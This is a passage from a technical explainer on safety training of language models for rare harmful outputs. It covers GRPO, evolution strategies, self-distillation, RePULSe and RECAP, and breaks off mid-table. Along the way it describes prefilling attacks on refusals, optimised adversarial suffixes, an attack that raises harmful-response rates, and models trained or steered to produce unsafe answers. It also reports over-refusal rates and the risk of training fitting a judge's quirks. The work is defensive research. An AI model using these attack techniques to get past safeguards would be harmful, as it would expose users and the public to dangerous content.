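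The model may also have learned something that the test could not detect. On validation prompts, with the system prompt present, the average reward rose from 0.845 at step 50 to 0.906 at step 150, the version that was tested. GRPO may have taught VibeThinker to follow the system prompt better without changing how it behaves when there is no system prompt. This is only a guess, because the validation and test also used different requests and sampling settings.

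Exploratory runs raise another doubt. The unsafe rate was 21.3 percent after training on 30 prompts, 23.7 on 50, 19.5 on 100, 17.4 on 500, 16.6 on 800 and 15.2 on 1,000. If these figures are comparable with the original 15.4 percent, training on the smallest sets made the model less safe. Zero gradients could not have caused that, but updates from a few unrepresentative prompts could have. The runs may have differed in seeds and budgets, so the trend is suggestive at best.

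### Exploring in the weights

The method that did lower the unsafe rate was ESPG, which combines evolution strategies with the same safety system prompt. Evolution strategies improve a model by trying random changes to its weights. One iteration of ESPG goes as follows:

1. The program makes 30 copies of the current model and adds a different draw of small Gaussian noise to the weights of each.
2. Each copy answers its own random selection of ten training prompts, once each.
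3. The judge grades the answers, and the average reward becomes the copy's fitness.
4. The program standardises the 30 fitness values, as GRPO does with the rewards in a group.
5. It averages the 30 noise draws, weighting each by its copy's standardised fitness, and moves the current weights a small step in that direction.
6. It also pulls the weights slightly back towards those of the original VibeThinker.

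In symbols, the update is

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \alpha\,\frac{1}{30}\sum_{i=1}^{30} z_i\,\epsilon_i - \alpha\lambda\,(\theta_t - \theta_{\text{base}})$$

where $\epsilon_i$ is the noise in copy $i$, $z_i$ its standardised fitness, $\alpha$ the step size and $\lambda$ the strength of the pull. With the settings Latif and colleagues used, each iteration removes 0.5 percent of the distance from the original weights. This keeps random movements from piling up over hundreds of noisy updates.

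Noise in the weights changes the model once, whereas a high sampling temperature disturbs every token separately. The changed model then writes the whole response, so the text can stay coherent while the behaviour shifts. This method also compares copies of the model instead of responses to one prompt, so if every copy refuses a given request, the copies can still differ on the other nine requests.

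But some of those differences are luck, because one copy may draw easier prompts than another. The method needs many samples to average this out, and the ESPG run generated 90,000 responses, compared with GRPO's 19,200. The researchers estimate that it still used slightly less computation than GRPO, not counting the judge, because it never calculates a gradient.

Rare failures are also a problem for evolution strategies. About 150 of the 300 responses in an iteration are to harmful requests. If the copies failed once in a thousand times, only about one iteration in seven would contain a failure. The update would then move the model away from one copy's noise, nearly all of which has nothing to do with the failure. The method would do better if the noise made failures more common in some copies, but VibeThinker failed too often for this experiment to test that.

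| Version | Unsafe outputs | MATH-200 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original VibeThinker-3B | 15.4% | 93.0% |
| GRPO, 1,000 prompts | 15.2% | 88.0% |
| Evolution strategies without the pull, 30 prompts | 13.8% | 91.5% |
| ESPG, 30 prompts | 9.9% | 92.5% |

ESPG brought the unsafe rate below that of Qwen2.5-3B and reduced the number of MATH-200 problems solved by one. The last two rows of the table give the fairest comparison, since they share their data, budget and random seed. They differ by 3.8 points (95 percent interval 1.6 to 6.1), which suggests that the pull towards the original weights mattered a good deal.

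The comparison with GRPO is much weaker. The two methods used different prompts, proportions of harmful requests and numbers of rollouts, and Latif and colleagues trained each version only once. They had also evaluated earlier trial runs on the same 200 test requests. The measurements were unstable until they took eight responses per request. In two evaluations with one greedy response per request, the GRPO model's unsafe rate was 3 points higher than the original model's in one and 5.5 points lower in the other.

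Claude Opus 4.8 graded both the training and the test, with nearly the same criteria. ESPG received about 3,000 rounds of grading per training prompt, compared with about 19 for GRPO, so it had more opportunity to fit the judge's quirks. Somewhat reassuringly, SORRY-Bench's own judge found that the share of harmful requests the model fulfilled fell from 38.5 percent to 19.0 percent after ESPG, though the two measurements may have used different settings. Nobody measured over-refusal, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the model refusing more requests of every kind.

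### Replacing the uniform groups

A developer can keep GRPO and change which prompts reach the update. *DAPO* (2025), an open training system for reasoning models, introduced the term "dynamic sampling" for discarding uniform groups and drawing new prompts until the batch is full.

How much generation this wastes depends on how common uniform (zero-variance) groups are. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) logged a standard GRPO run on mathematics problems with groups of eight in *EP-GRPO*, and found such groups in 58.77 percent of the 16,882 training steps. The share rose from 53.6 percent early in the run to 61.8 percent late. At 58.77 percent, dynamic sampling would have to generate about 2.4 groups for each one it kept.

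The measured overhead is close to that. In the mathematics training reported in *LEEPS* (Liang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), dynamic sampling raised the number of rollouts from 573,000 to 1.26 million for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and from 369,000 to 768,000 for a 7-billion-parameter model. Training took 53 and 36 percent longer, respectively, and average test scores rose by 1.0 and 0.4 points.

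Doubling the rollouts is practical, but a model that already refuses would need far more. At a failure rate of 0.1 percent per prompt, filling a batch of eight mixed groups would take about 8,000 rollouts instead of 64. The filter also favours prompts that already give varied results. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) criticises dynamic sampling for this, because with a fixed group size the filter nearly always drops prompts with very low or very high success rates. In safety training, that includes prompts on which the model fails once in a thousand tries. *Reinforce-Ada* instead varies the number of samples per prompt, and it can work alongside dynamic sampling.

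### Predicting which prompts will split

It would be cheaper to avoid the uniform groups before generating them. Ellison, Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *Where Groups Split*, do this with a method called Aperture. They first train the model briefly on 512 prompts from the pool. Then they sample four responses to every prompt from the original model and four from the briefly trained one, which gives two estimates of the prompt's success rate. The prompt's score is

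$$s = \nu(p_1)\,\bigl[(1-p_0)^G - (1-p_1)^G\bigr]_+$$

where $p_0$ and $p_1$ are the estimates before and after the brief training, $G$ is the group size, and $\nu(p_1)$ is the chance of a mixed group at the later rate. The bracket is the drop in the chance that the whole group fails, and negative values count as zero. Aperture therefore favours prompts that are leaving uniform failure but have not yet reached uniform success. The main run draws high-scoring prompts more often and keeps some probability for all the others.

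On mathematics with a 1.7-billion-parameter model, Aperture raised the share of mixed groups from 45.8 to 60.7 percent and accuracy from 37.7 to 39.5 percent. Dynamic sampling alone reached 38.5 percent accuracy, and the two together reached 40.1 percent. The preparation used 14.7 percent as many rollouts as the main run.

The formula suits prompts on which a model always fails, but it would do little for a model that always refuses. If all four responses are safe at both measurements, the two estimates are equal and the score is zero. Four responses would also nearly always miss a failure rate of 1 percent. Safety training moves these prompts further towards uniform success, so there is no shift to mixed results for the score to predict.

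Liang and colleagues' own method, LEEPS, might transfer better. It splits each batch between prompts whose last group had mixed results and prompts that are new or whose last group had uniform results. It chooses among the second kind using the success rates of similar prompts, with similarity measured from the model's internal representations. LEEPS could then retry an adversarial prompt that has produced eight refusals because similar prompts have produced failures. On mathematics, LEEPS beat dynamic sampling by 1.1 points for the smaller model and 2.0 for the larger one, with no more rollouts than plain GRPO.

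These figures for dynamic sampling and prompt selection come from mathematics, so they show that the methods save computation when success rates vary widely, but not that the methods find rare safety failures. Latif and colleagues tried a larger prompt pool on safety data. It may have prevented the harm seen with small prompt sets, but it did not clearly lower the unsafe rate from its starting point.

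*CHASE* (2026) reports the same loss of variance in safety training, but with a model that initially complied with every prompt in a class of adversarial rewrites. GRPO taught it to refuse 48 percent of them. The researchers then sampled the trained model at a temperature of 1.5 and used its best refusals as examples for supervised training. Where no sample was a refusal, a language model wrote one. This works because the rare output is the one they want the model to imitate. For a model that already refuses, the same procedure would mostly collect more refusals.

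### Learning from a copy with safety hints

One advantage of imitation over GRPO is that it needs only one response per prompt. *EOPSA* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses this in a method where the model learns from itself. The teacher is a frozen copy of the original model that receives hints along with each request. For a harmful request, the hints are instructions to identify the intent and the risks, and to refuse without partial help. The student is the model being trained, and it receives only the request.

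In on-policy self-distillation, the student writes a response. At each token, the program compares the student's next-token probabilities with the teacher's at the same point in the response, and adjusts the student towards the teacher. A single unsafe response yields corrections at many positions, even if all the student's other responses would have been just as unsafe. The student is also trained without the hints, which it won't have in deployment, whereas VibeThinker was trained with its system prompt and tested without it.

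Guan, Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI introduced an earlier form of this idea, deliberative alignment, in 2024. They gave a model written safety specifications, had it produce reasoning and answers that applied them, and trained a model on the results without the specifications in the prompt. They then trained it further with reinforcement learning. In the first, supervised stage, the model imitates finished responses, whereas in on-policy self-distillation the student writes the text and the teacher corrects it.

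Liu and colleagues found two weaknesses in the basic version. The first is that the further an unsafe response has gone, the less often the teacher can steer it back to safety, even with the hints. They measure this by letting the student write the opening of a response and counting how often the teacher's continuation makes it safe. EOPSA checks this rate every 50 steps for openings of 128, 256 and 1,024 tokens, and limits the student's responses to the longest length at which the teacher succeeds at least 75 percent of the time. In the run they describe, the limit started at 128 tokens and rose to 1,024 at step 50.

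The other weakness is that much of the correction concerns style. About 8 percent of tokens accounted for 80 percent of the difference between teacher and student, and 71 percent of those tokens had nothing to do with safety. EOPSA therefore keeps only positions where the teacher's most likely token turns towards refusal or towards weighing the request, or where either model's most likely token names a risk. It finds these positions with a word list that a language model compiles beforehand. For the smallest model, this left about seven tokens per response to learn from, compared with 654 in the basic version.

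| Model | Safe before | Safe, GRPO | Safe, EOPSA | Over-refusal, GRPO | Over-refusal, EOPSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 54.4% | 83.7% | 91.2% | 13.4% | 6.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 71.4% | 95.1% | 98.1% | 7.4% | 6.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 45.2% | 85.4% | 96.1% | 8.2% | 14.6% |

The safety figures are averages over four sets of harmful requests. Before training, the models refused at most 1.4 percent of harmless requests. EOPSA was safer than GRPO in all three cases and preserved reasoning better, but on the 7-billion-parameter model it also refused many more harmless requests. The length limit and the word list each helped. On the smallest model, the basic version reached 83.5 percent, adding only the length limit raised this to 86.1, and adding only the word list raised it to 89.2.

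GRPO also did well here, unlike in the VibeThinker run. The smallest Qwen model failed on 46 percent of harmful requests, so up to 87 percent of its groups of four could have been mixed at the start. Its learning rate was also five times VibeThinker's. GRPO can teach safety to a model that fails often, so VibeThinker's result should not count as evidence against the algorithm in general.

All the models in the table failed often before training, so EOPSA's success does not show that it can remove rare failures. In the earlier model with two outcomes and one adjustable number, the gradient of the distillation loss is $p - q$, where $p$ and $q$ are the probabilities that the student and teacher give the unsafe outcome. When failures are rare and $q$ is close to zero, this is about as small as the exact reward gradient, $p(1-p)$. The advantage of distillation is that every response provides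 this gradient, including the refusals.

EOPSA's filter removes even that gain. It drops every position where teacher and student have the same most likely token, and a student that refuses 99.9 percent of the time will usually agree with the teacher at the point where it chooses between refusing and complying. The teacher has nothing to correct until the student samples the unsafe opening.

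## Searching for a model's own rare failures: RePULSe

Zhao and colleagues train a second language model to find unsafe outputs rather than waiting for the policy to sample them. Their method, RePULSe (short for "reducing the probability of undesirable low-reward sequences"), keeps the prompt fixed. The second model learns to write the outputs that the reward model scores worst, while the policy learns to make those outputs less likely. RePULSe thus looks for failures that a given prompt, adversarial or ordinary, already causes occasionally, whereas an attacker that rewrites prompts looks for prompts that cause failures.

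### Which failures to look for

The output with the lowest possible reward may be a string that the policy would never write, so training against it would be wasted effort. RePULSe therefore searches for outputs that are both bad and reasonably likely. It defines a target distribution by multiplying the policy's probability by a factor that grows as the reward falls:

$$\tau(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,e^{-\beta r(x,y)}}{Z(x)}$$

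Here $Z(x)$ is the sum of the numerator over all possible outputs, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. $\beta$ sets how strongly the target is weighted toward low-reward outputs. If two outputs have the same reward and the policy is ten times as likely to write one as the other, that one is also ten times as likely under the target.

The table applies this to an invented prompt with four possible outputs, using $\beta = 2$.

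| Output | Policy's probability | Reward | Probability × $e^{-2r}$ | Share of target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 95% | 2 | 0.017 | 0.6% |
| Evasive answer | 4.9% | 0 | 0.049 | 1.6% |
| Dangerous answer | 0.1% | −4 | 2.98 | 97.8% |
| Bizarre, even worse answer | 0.000001% | −6 | 0.0016 | 0.05% |

The dangerous answer rises from 0.1% of outputs to nearly 98%. The bizarre answer has an even lower reward, but the policy is so unlikely to write it that it stays rare in the target distribution.

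That balance depends on $\beta$. At $\beta = 10$, one point of reward outweighs a 22,000-fold difference in probability, and the bizarre answer would make up almost all of the target. Zhao and colleagues usually got their best results with $\beta$ between 5 and 30, so their search probably focused more on the very worst outputs than this example does.

The target also changes during training because it depends on the current policy. Once the policy learns to avoid one failure, other failures make up a larger share of the target. A few trials with a fixed target based on the original model gave worse results.

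### Learning to write the failures

Sampling from the target directly is impractical, because computing $Z(x)$ would mean adding up every possible output. RePULSe samples instead from the proposal, a complete language model $q$ that can start as a copy of the policy. Importance weights then correct for the difference between the proposal and the target:

$$w(y) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,e^{-\beta r(x,y)}}{q(y \mid x)}$$

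Dividing each weight by the sum of the weights for that prompt makes them add up to 1, so there is no need to know $Z(x)$. The estimates are slightly biased when there are few samples.

Suppose that the proposal in the example has learned to refuse 40 percent of the time, give the evasive answer 20 percent of the time and give the dangerous answer 40 percent of the time. Five samples might then contain two refusals, one evasive answer and two dangerous answers. Each refusal has a weight of 0.04, the evasive answer 0.25 and each dangerous answer 7.5. After each weight is divided by the sum of all five, the two dangerous answers carry 97.8 percent of the weight, just as in the target. If the five samples came from the policy instead, only one set in 200 would include a dangerous answer.

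This proposal never writes the bizarre answer, and no weight can make up for an output that is missing from the sample. The proposal therefore has to cover as many kinds of failure as possible. To encourage this, Zhao and colleagues train it to minimise the KL divergence in a particular direction:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\tau \,\|\, q) = \sum_y \tau(y \mid x)\,\log\frac{\tau(y \mid x)}{q(y \mid x)}$$

Suppose the target is split evenly between two kinds of failure and the proposal produces only one of them. This divergence is then infinite, because the proposal gives no probability to half of the target. With $\tau$ and $q$ swapped, it is only $\log 2$, or about 0.69. Minimising the swapped version, as ordinary reinforcement learning with a KL penalty does, can therefore leave a model that produces only one kind of output. That may be fine for a model that needs one good answer, but a proposal that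 finds only one kind of failure would leave the policy's other failures uncorrected.

Zhao and colleagues also found that the proposal could get stuck when trained with a simpler loss for the same objective. If all its samples for a prompt were identical, the update made that output even more likely, whether or not it was a failure. The loss they adopted has an extra term that cancels the update in this case.

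### Lowering what the search finds

The policy's update combines ordinary reinforcement learning with a term that lowers the probability of outputs from the target:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[(r - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right] - \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \tau}\left[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the strength of the new term. Values between 0.1 and 0.2 usually worked best. Larger values lowered average performance too much, and smaller ones removed fewer failures.

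In the four-output example, suppose the policy has a separate adjustable score for each output, as in a softmax. The ordinary term pushes the dangerous answer's score down by 0.006, its probability times how far its reward is below the average. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the new term pushes it down by 0.098, about 17 times as much. If training cuts the dangerous answer's probability to one in 100,000, the ordinary term's push shrinks to 0.00006, but the new term's is still 0.03.

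In the earlier model with two outcomes and one adjustable number, reducing the failure rate from 1 percent to 0.1 percent takes about 900 units of time without the new term and about 23 with it, using $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\beta = 10$. With the term, the next tenfold reduction takes about 27. These figures assume perfect samples from the target, which a real proposal can only approximate.

Zhao and colleagues tried applying ordinary reinforcement learning to the proposal's samples as well, with the average reward of those samples as the baseline, and it worked badly. When nearly all the samples are failures, the mildest failure scores above average, so the update makes it more likely. The policy soon learned to write outputs that were bad but not the worst. GRPO would have the same problem with a group of failures that differ in severity.

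### Exact probabilities in a two-token experiment

In the two-token DistilGPT2 experiment, a toxicity classifier supplied the reward. An output counted as a failure if it contained any of 19 tokens, mostly swear words, and this list was not used in training. Zhao and colleagues could calculate the total failure probability by running the model once for the first token and then about 50,000 more times for the second, covering nearly every possible first token.

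The failure probability fell throughout the run under RePULSe but levelled off under PPO and REINFORCE. RePULSe ended with a much lower failure probability at almost the same average reward.

At the end of training, the proposal closely followed the policy. The policy typically repeated a neutral word, as in "member member", and the proposal typically wrote the same word followed by a vulgar one. The repetition was a side effect of the classifier's quirks and the lack of a KL penalty. With a strong KL penalty, the policy's outputs were much more varied. In that setting, RePULSe still reached a lower failure probability than a modified-reward version of REINFORCE with a similar average return (reward minus the KL penalty).

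### Two larger models

Zhao and colleagues then trained two chat models on 20,000 prompts, some adversarial and some ordinary. They counted an output as a failure if its reward fell below a fixed threshold.

| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | SmolLM-135M-Instruct | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct |
| Maximum output | 20 tokens | 100 tokens |
| Usual range of rewards | −7 to 7 | −10 to 10 |
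| Failure threshold | −5 | −7 |
| Random seeds | 10 | 5 |
| Test outputs per seed | 50,000 | 10,000 |

The thresholds are strict, so some real failures went uncounted. Most outputs that scored below them were clearly bad on inspection, while nonsense and irrelevant answers usually scored somewhat higher.

RePULSe has to sample from both the policy and the proposal, which roughly doubles the computation per step. To keep the comparison fair, every method got the same total number of samples, so RePULSe made half as many policy updates as the others. Even so, it had lower failure rates than the alternatives for a given average return, at least where failures were rarest. Its advantage was larger when all methods made the same number of policy updates.

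Once training is nearly complete, the KL penalty makes a trade-off between return and failures unavoidable. The policy with the highest return still produces a few of the original model's failures, because removing them entirely would increase the KL penalty by more than it would increase the reward. Any policy with fewer failures therefore has a lower return.

The failures were so rare that they were hard to measure. As a second test, the researchers measured the average reward of the worst 0.01 percent of outputs for the smaller model and the worst 0.3 percent for the larger one, shares chosen to roughly match the failure thresholds. If failures were about that common, one run of the smaller model would produce only about five in its 50,000 test outputs. Both measures led to similar conclusions.

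The result also depends on training for long enough. Zhao and colleagues chose fairly strong KL penalties so that the runs would come close to convergence, and doubling the length of the ordinary runs then helped only modestly. With weaker penalties, RePULSe could still outperform ordinary training with the same number of policy updates, but it did much worse than ordinary training with twice as many. The researchers expect RePULSe to eventually outperform ordinary training in that case too, but they lacked the computing power to check. A developer whose model is still improving quickly would probably do better to use the samples for ordinary training first.

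The RePULSe experiments also tested the models against optimised suffixes. For each of ten held-out prompts, an algorithm used the model's gradients over 250 steps to optimise a ten-token suffix that would make a harmful answer more likely. The model then answered the resulting prompt 1,000 times. A single answer below the threshold counted as a successful attack, so an attack that produced such answers only 0.1 percent of the time would still count as successful 63 percent of the time. RePULSe appeared to lower the attack success rate in both settings, but for the larger model this was clear only at higher values of $\alpha$. With ten prompts, each success changes a run's rate by ten percentage points.

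The same reward model supplied the training signal and defined failure in the test, so some of the improvement may reflect the reward model's quirks. The outputs were also very short. Near the end of training, the smaller model typically answered a dangerous request by praising the question and saying it was an AI without personal experiences, and then reached the token limit. Such a reply avoids a low score, but we can't tell from it what the model would have written next.

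### Alternatives that sample from the policy

The simplest way to collect failures is rejection sampling, which draws samples from the policy and keeps only the failures. Each time the failure rate falls tenfold, this takes ten times as many samples per failure. Zhao and colleagues tested a similar method that used RePULSe's update but reweighted samples from the policy instead of the proposal. RePULSe achieved a better trade-off, so its advantage does not come from the extra loss term alone.

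Researchers can also use an attack to make an aligned model fail more often. In *From Threat to Tool*, Chae, Jin and Kim (2025) used an attack called RAAI to raise the harmful-response rate of Llama 3.1 8B from 2.15 percent to as much as 61.04 percent, averaged over four benchmarks. They then used such responses as the rejected examples in preference training. They trained less well-aligned models instead of Llama, because the benefit would have been hard to see on Llama.

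Another approach changes the reward so that bad outputs count for more. A common transformation subtracts $\alpha e^{-\beta r}$ from the reward. With both constants set to 1, a reward of 2 hardly changes, but a reward of −4 becomes about −59. In expectation, RePULSe's extra term does the same thing, except that it also divides the subtracted amount by $Z(x)$. As failures become rarer, $Z(x)$ shrinks and the penalty grows to compensate. Neither penalty affects a failure that does not appear among the samples, so RePULSe needs the proposal.

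Risk-sensitive reinforcement learning replaces the average reward with a measure of how bad the worst outcomes are. The most common measure is conditional value at risk, or CVaR, which is the average reward of the worst fraction $c$ of outputs:

$$\text{CVaR}_c = \mathbb{E}\left[R \mid R \le t_c\right]$$

Here $t_c$ is the reward threshold for the worst fraction $c$ of outputs. The policy gradient for CVaR excludes outputs with rewards above $t_c$ and scales each remaining output's contribution by how far its reward is below $t_c$, divided by $c$.

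*Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Dinesha et al., 2025) applied this to GPT-2 and the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J. The models had to continue film reviews in a positive tone and toxic comments in a non-toxic one. Training began with complete batches, so the model could learn what successful responses looked like, then gradually narrowed to the prompts with the worst results. The risk-averse version did better than ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback, especially on the riskiest prompts. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) builds on this objective with a model that takes the desired level of risk as an input.

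Many prompts in those tasks often led to bad outputs, so the worst fraction of a batch contained plenty to learn from. For a model that refuses 99.9 percent of the time, with a reward of 1 for safe outputs and 0 for unsafe ones, setting $c$ to 5 percent gives $t_c = 1$. Refusals then contribute nothing to the update, and each failure counts about 20 times as much as in ordinary training, but failures are no easier to find.

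A harsher view of rare losses can help when the failures do turn up. *TAP* (2026) studies AI agents whose risky actions usually succeed and occasionally cause severe damage. Checking first costs a little reward every time, so GRPO, which maximises the average, learned to skip the check. It left all three open models less safe than before training. *TAP* replaces the average with the certainty equivalent under an exponential utility, which in terms of reward is

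$$-\frac{1}{\beta}\log \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[e^{-\beta r(x,y)}\right]$$

All three models became safer than both their untrained and GRPO-trained versions, and increasing the penalty within GRPO did not have the same effect. The gradient of this expression is $-\frac{1}{\beta}\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \tau}[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)]$, the same as RePULSe's extra term apart from a constant factor. RePULSe can therefore be understood as adding a risk-averse objective to the ordinary one, with a learned search for the outputs that most affect the risk-averse objective.

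### When the starting model rarely fails

The most serious objection to RePULSe, which Zhao and colleagues raise themselves, is that the proposal may learn too little if the starting model is already well trained. If the proposal starts as a copy of such a model, nearly all its first samples will be refusals. When those refusals all earn the same reward, their weights are nearly equal and can't guide the search.

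Graded rewards help to some extent. At $\beta = 10$, a refusal that scores 0.1 lower than another has 2.7 times the weight if the two are equally likely under both the policy and the proposal. The proposal can then move step by step towards outputs that the reward model likes less, and may eventually reach real failures. This is one reason Zhao and colleagues preferred the exponential target to a target that keeps only outputs scoring below a threshold, which gives no signal until a sample falls below it. But the search may also lead to outputs that score badly for other reasons. On harmless prompts, the trained proposals tended to write nonsense.

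Failures were also easy to find in Llama-3.2-1B, the larger of the two chat models. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five safety-trained models on 313 harmful requests without adversarial wording. Llama-3.2-1B gave a harmful answer to 16.6 percent of the requests under greedy decoding, and to 99.5 percent at least once in 10,000 samples. For Olmo-3-7B the figures were 0.3 and 17.9 percent. On the other 82 percent of requests, Olmo's failure rate is probably below about 0.03 percent, so a proposal that started as a copy of Olmo would produce far fewer failures to learn from.

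Angell and colleagues instead build their proposal by shifting the model's internal activations to make it less safe. They then reweight its outputs to estimate how often the original model would fail. This takes 10 to 20 times fewer samples than sampling from the original, and 500 samples are enough to estimate a probability of around one in 10,000. The less safe model might give RePULSe's proposal a better starting point, since Zhao and colleagues allow any method of sampling from the target, but building it requires examples of unsafe behaviour.

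Needing examples of a rare event is itself a problem because those examples are rare, as Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*. Their method trains a copy of the model to produce the event, guided by a substitute score that gives useful feedback before the event has occurred. It also monitors the importance weights and keeps the copy closer to the original when the weights become unstable. The researchers tested the method on more than 300 events, with probabilities as low as one in a billion, using GPT-2 Small and a 2.6-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model. In their simplest test, which looked for particular tokens, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling for the rarest events, even counting the training of the copy.

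A good substitute score may be harder to write for "gives dangerous help" than for a particular token. Still, the result suggests that a trained proposal can find failures that would almost never turn up by chance. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) searches without training a proposal, by repeatedly editing a completion and accepting or rejecting each edit. When Yang and colleagues tested a method of this kind, it found no events with probabilities below about one in 100,000.

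These 2026 methods estimate how often failures happen but do not train the model to avoid them. They suggest that RePULSe's search for failures could work at lower probabilities than Zhao and colleagues tested, but they do not show whether the policy update would still work there. Long outputs are also harder to handle because a few samples can end up with nearly all the importance weight, as with high-temperature rollouts. RePULSe's longest outputs were 100 tokens, while a reasoning model may write thousands.

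### A proposal trained to be harmful

RePULSe trains the proposal to give harmful answers. Zhao and colleagues warn that a capable proposal could do serious damage if someone leaked, stole or released it. They also argue that RePULSe gives attackers little new, since they could train a similar model using ordinary reinforcement learning with the reward reversed. The proposal tends to become less harmful as the policy improves, because its target is built from the policy's own probabilities. A developer would still need to protect the proposal at least as carefully as the policy, including copies saved early in training.

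One way to avoid the risk is to search without a harmful model. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample only from the original model but stop at intervals to decide which partial responses to continue:

1. The program starts many responses with equal weights and extends each by some number of tokens.
2. It groups the partial responses by how likely they seem to end in failure, for example by using the model's internal representations.
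3. It gives each group about the same number of continuations, copying responses in small groups and dropping some from large ones.
4. It adjusts the weights so that each group keeps its total probability, and repeats the process until the responses are complete.

The total weight of the responses that end in failure is an unbiased estimate of the failure probability. Poor grouping makes the search less efficient but does not bias this estimate. The program can also reuse the same samples if the definition of failure changes, whereas a proposal trained for the old definition may miss the new failures. But the program still samples each step towards failure from the original model. If that model almost always refuses in its first few words, the program has no promising partial responses to copy until it samples one that begins differently.

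## Starting the model from unsafe reasoning: RECAP

A training program can also write a different beginning itself, and with a reasoning model it can prefill the start of the reasoning instead of the answer. Attackers already use prefilling to get around refusals. In *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking* (2026), first released in October 2025, Peng, Chen and colleagues from Meta, Georgia Tech and IBM turned it into a training method called RECAP. RECAP starts the policy from another model's unsafe reasoning on some harmful prompts and from over-cautious reasoning on some harmless ones, then rewards the policy for recovering.

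### How far an opening carries a model

Peng and colleagues first checked whether models correct bad reasoning without special training. They tested five models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, which the company DeepSeek had trained to imitate its reasoning model R1. The models answered the 313 harmful requests in the StrongREJECT test set, and GPT-4o judged the final answers. The researchers then repeated the test, starting each model with the first 200 words of reasoning from the smallest of the five, which was also the least safe.

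The average share of safe answers from the other four models fell from 58 to 37 percent, a relative drop of 36.4 percent. The largest model was the safest on its own but fell the furthest, from 72 to 35 percent.

Safer openings also led to safer answers. When the smallest DeepSeek model continued the largest one's reasoning, its share of safe answers rose from 14 to 51 percent. Qwen3-4B, which comes from a different developer, gave 95 percent safe answers on its own, 77 percent after the smallest DeepSeek model's openings and 84 percent after the largest one's. Even the largest model's openings lowered Qwen3-4B's share, probably because they were less safe than what it would have written itself.

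*Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps* (2026) tested the reverse on models that also take images. It reports that inserting a short correction in the first one to three reasoning steps was usually enough to make the whole output safe.

### What the policy trains on

RECAP prepares the prefills before reinforcement learning begins. For each harmful prompt, a weakly aligned 7-billion-parameter model writes five reasoning traces at a temperature of 0.9. RECAP keeps one that a guard model (a classifier for harmful text) labels unsafe or, if there is none, the one it rates least likely to be safe. For harmless prompts, RECAP uses reasoning from the same 7-billion-parameter model after fine-tuning it on refusals until it refuses too much. It cuts each trace to 500 words and attaches the traces as prefills to half of the harmful and harmless prompts.

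During training, the policy writes 16 continuations of each prefill. Judges score only the final answers, so the policy earns nothing extra for reasoning well along the way. The objective is that of DAPO, the variant of GRPO that discards uniform groups, with one change:

$$\mathcal{J} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{\sum_i (|o_i| - \ell)}\sum_{i=1}^{16}\;\sum_{t=\ell+1}^{|o_i|}\min\left(\rho_{i,t}\hat{A}_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,0.8,\,1.28)\,\hat{A}_i\right)\right]$$

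Here $|o_i|$ is the length of rollout $i$ including the prefill, and $\ell$ is the length of the prefill, which is zero for ordinary prompts. $\hat{A}_i$ is the group advantage, and $\rho_{i,t}$ is GRPO's probability ratio for each token. The inner sum starts at $\ell + 1$, so the policy trains only on tokens it generated.

Leaving the prefill out of the loss matters more in some algorithms than in others. In DAPO, the gradient contributions of the prefill tokens would at first cancel out anyway, because all 16 rollouts share the prefill and their advantages add up to zero. The original GRPO divides each rollout's loss by its length, which gives tokens in shorter rollouts more weight. If recoveries were shorter than unsafe answers, including the prefill would make the policy more likely to write unsafe openings.

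The program discards a group if every reward is zero or every reward is above a threshold. The safety reward is a continuous score, so without the threshold, small differences between refusals could drive the updates.

### Why mixed groups become more likely

Suppose that a policy starts reasoning unsafely on 0.2 percent of its attempts at a prompt, that half of those attempts end in an unsafe answer, and that it never fails in any other way. Its failure rate is then 0.1 percent, and only 1.6 percent of groups of 16 would be mixed. Prefilling the unsafe reasoning starts every rollout at a point where half fail, so practically every group is mixed. The gradient on the choice between recovering and continuing is also 500 times larger, because it is no longer multiplied by the 0.2 percent chance of reaching that point.

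This is an inference, because Peng and colleagues did not report the share of mixed groups. The Qwen3-4B test gives it some support, since unsafe openings raised the model's failure rate from 4.8 to 23.3 percent. If every prompt had the same failure rate, the share of mixed groups of 16 would rise from 54 to 99 percent. Failure rates differ between prompts, so the real shares would be lower.

The method also depends on the policy sometimes following the unsafe opening. GPT-oss-20B, an open model from OpenAI, rarely does. *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models* (Zhou, Zare Zade and colleagues, 2026) later found that it gave no unsafe answers to the StrongREJECT requests without prefills and about four with them. A trainer would probably need more persuasive openings to get mixed groups from such a model.

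Prefilled groups teach the policy to recover from unsafe reasoning but not to avoid starting it, because the policy doesn't write the opening. It can learn to avoid unsafe openings only from ordinary prompts.

### Results with and without prefills

Peng and colleagues trained two of the DeepSeek models, with 8 and 14 billion parameters, on 5,000 prompts. Of these, 1,000 were harmful, 1,000 were harmless prompts that tend to provoke refusals, and 3,000 were mathematics problems, which never had prefills. The baseline was DAPO on the same prompts without prefills. The first four rows of the table give the percentage of safe answers, and the XSTest row gives the percentage of helpful ones.

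| Test | 8B, untrained | 8B, DAPO | 8B, RECAP | 14B, DAPO | 14B, RECAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
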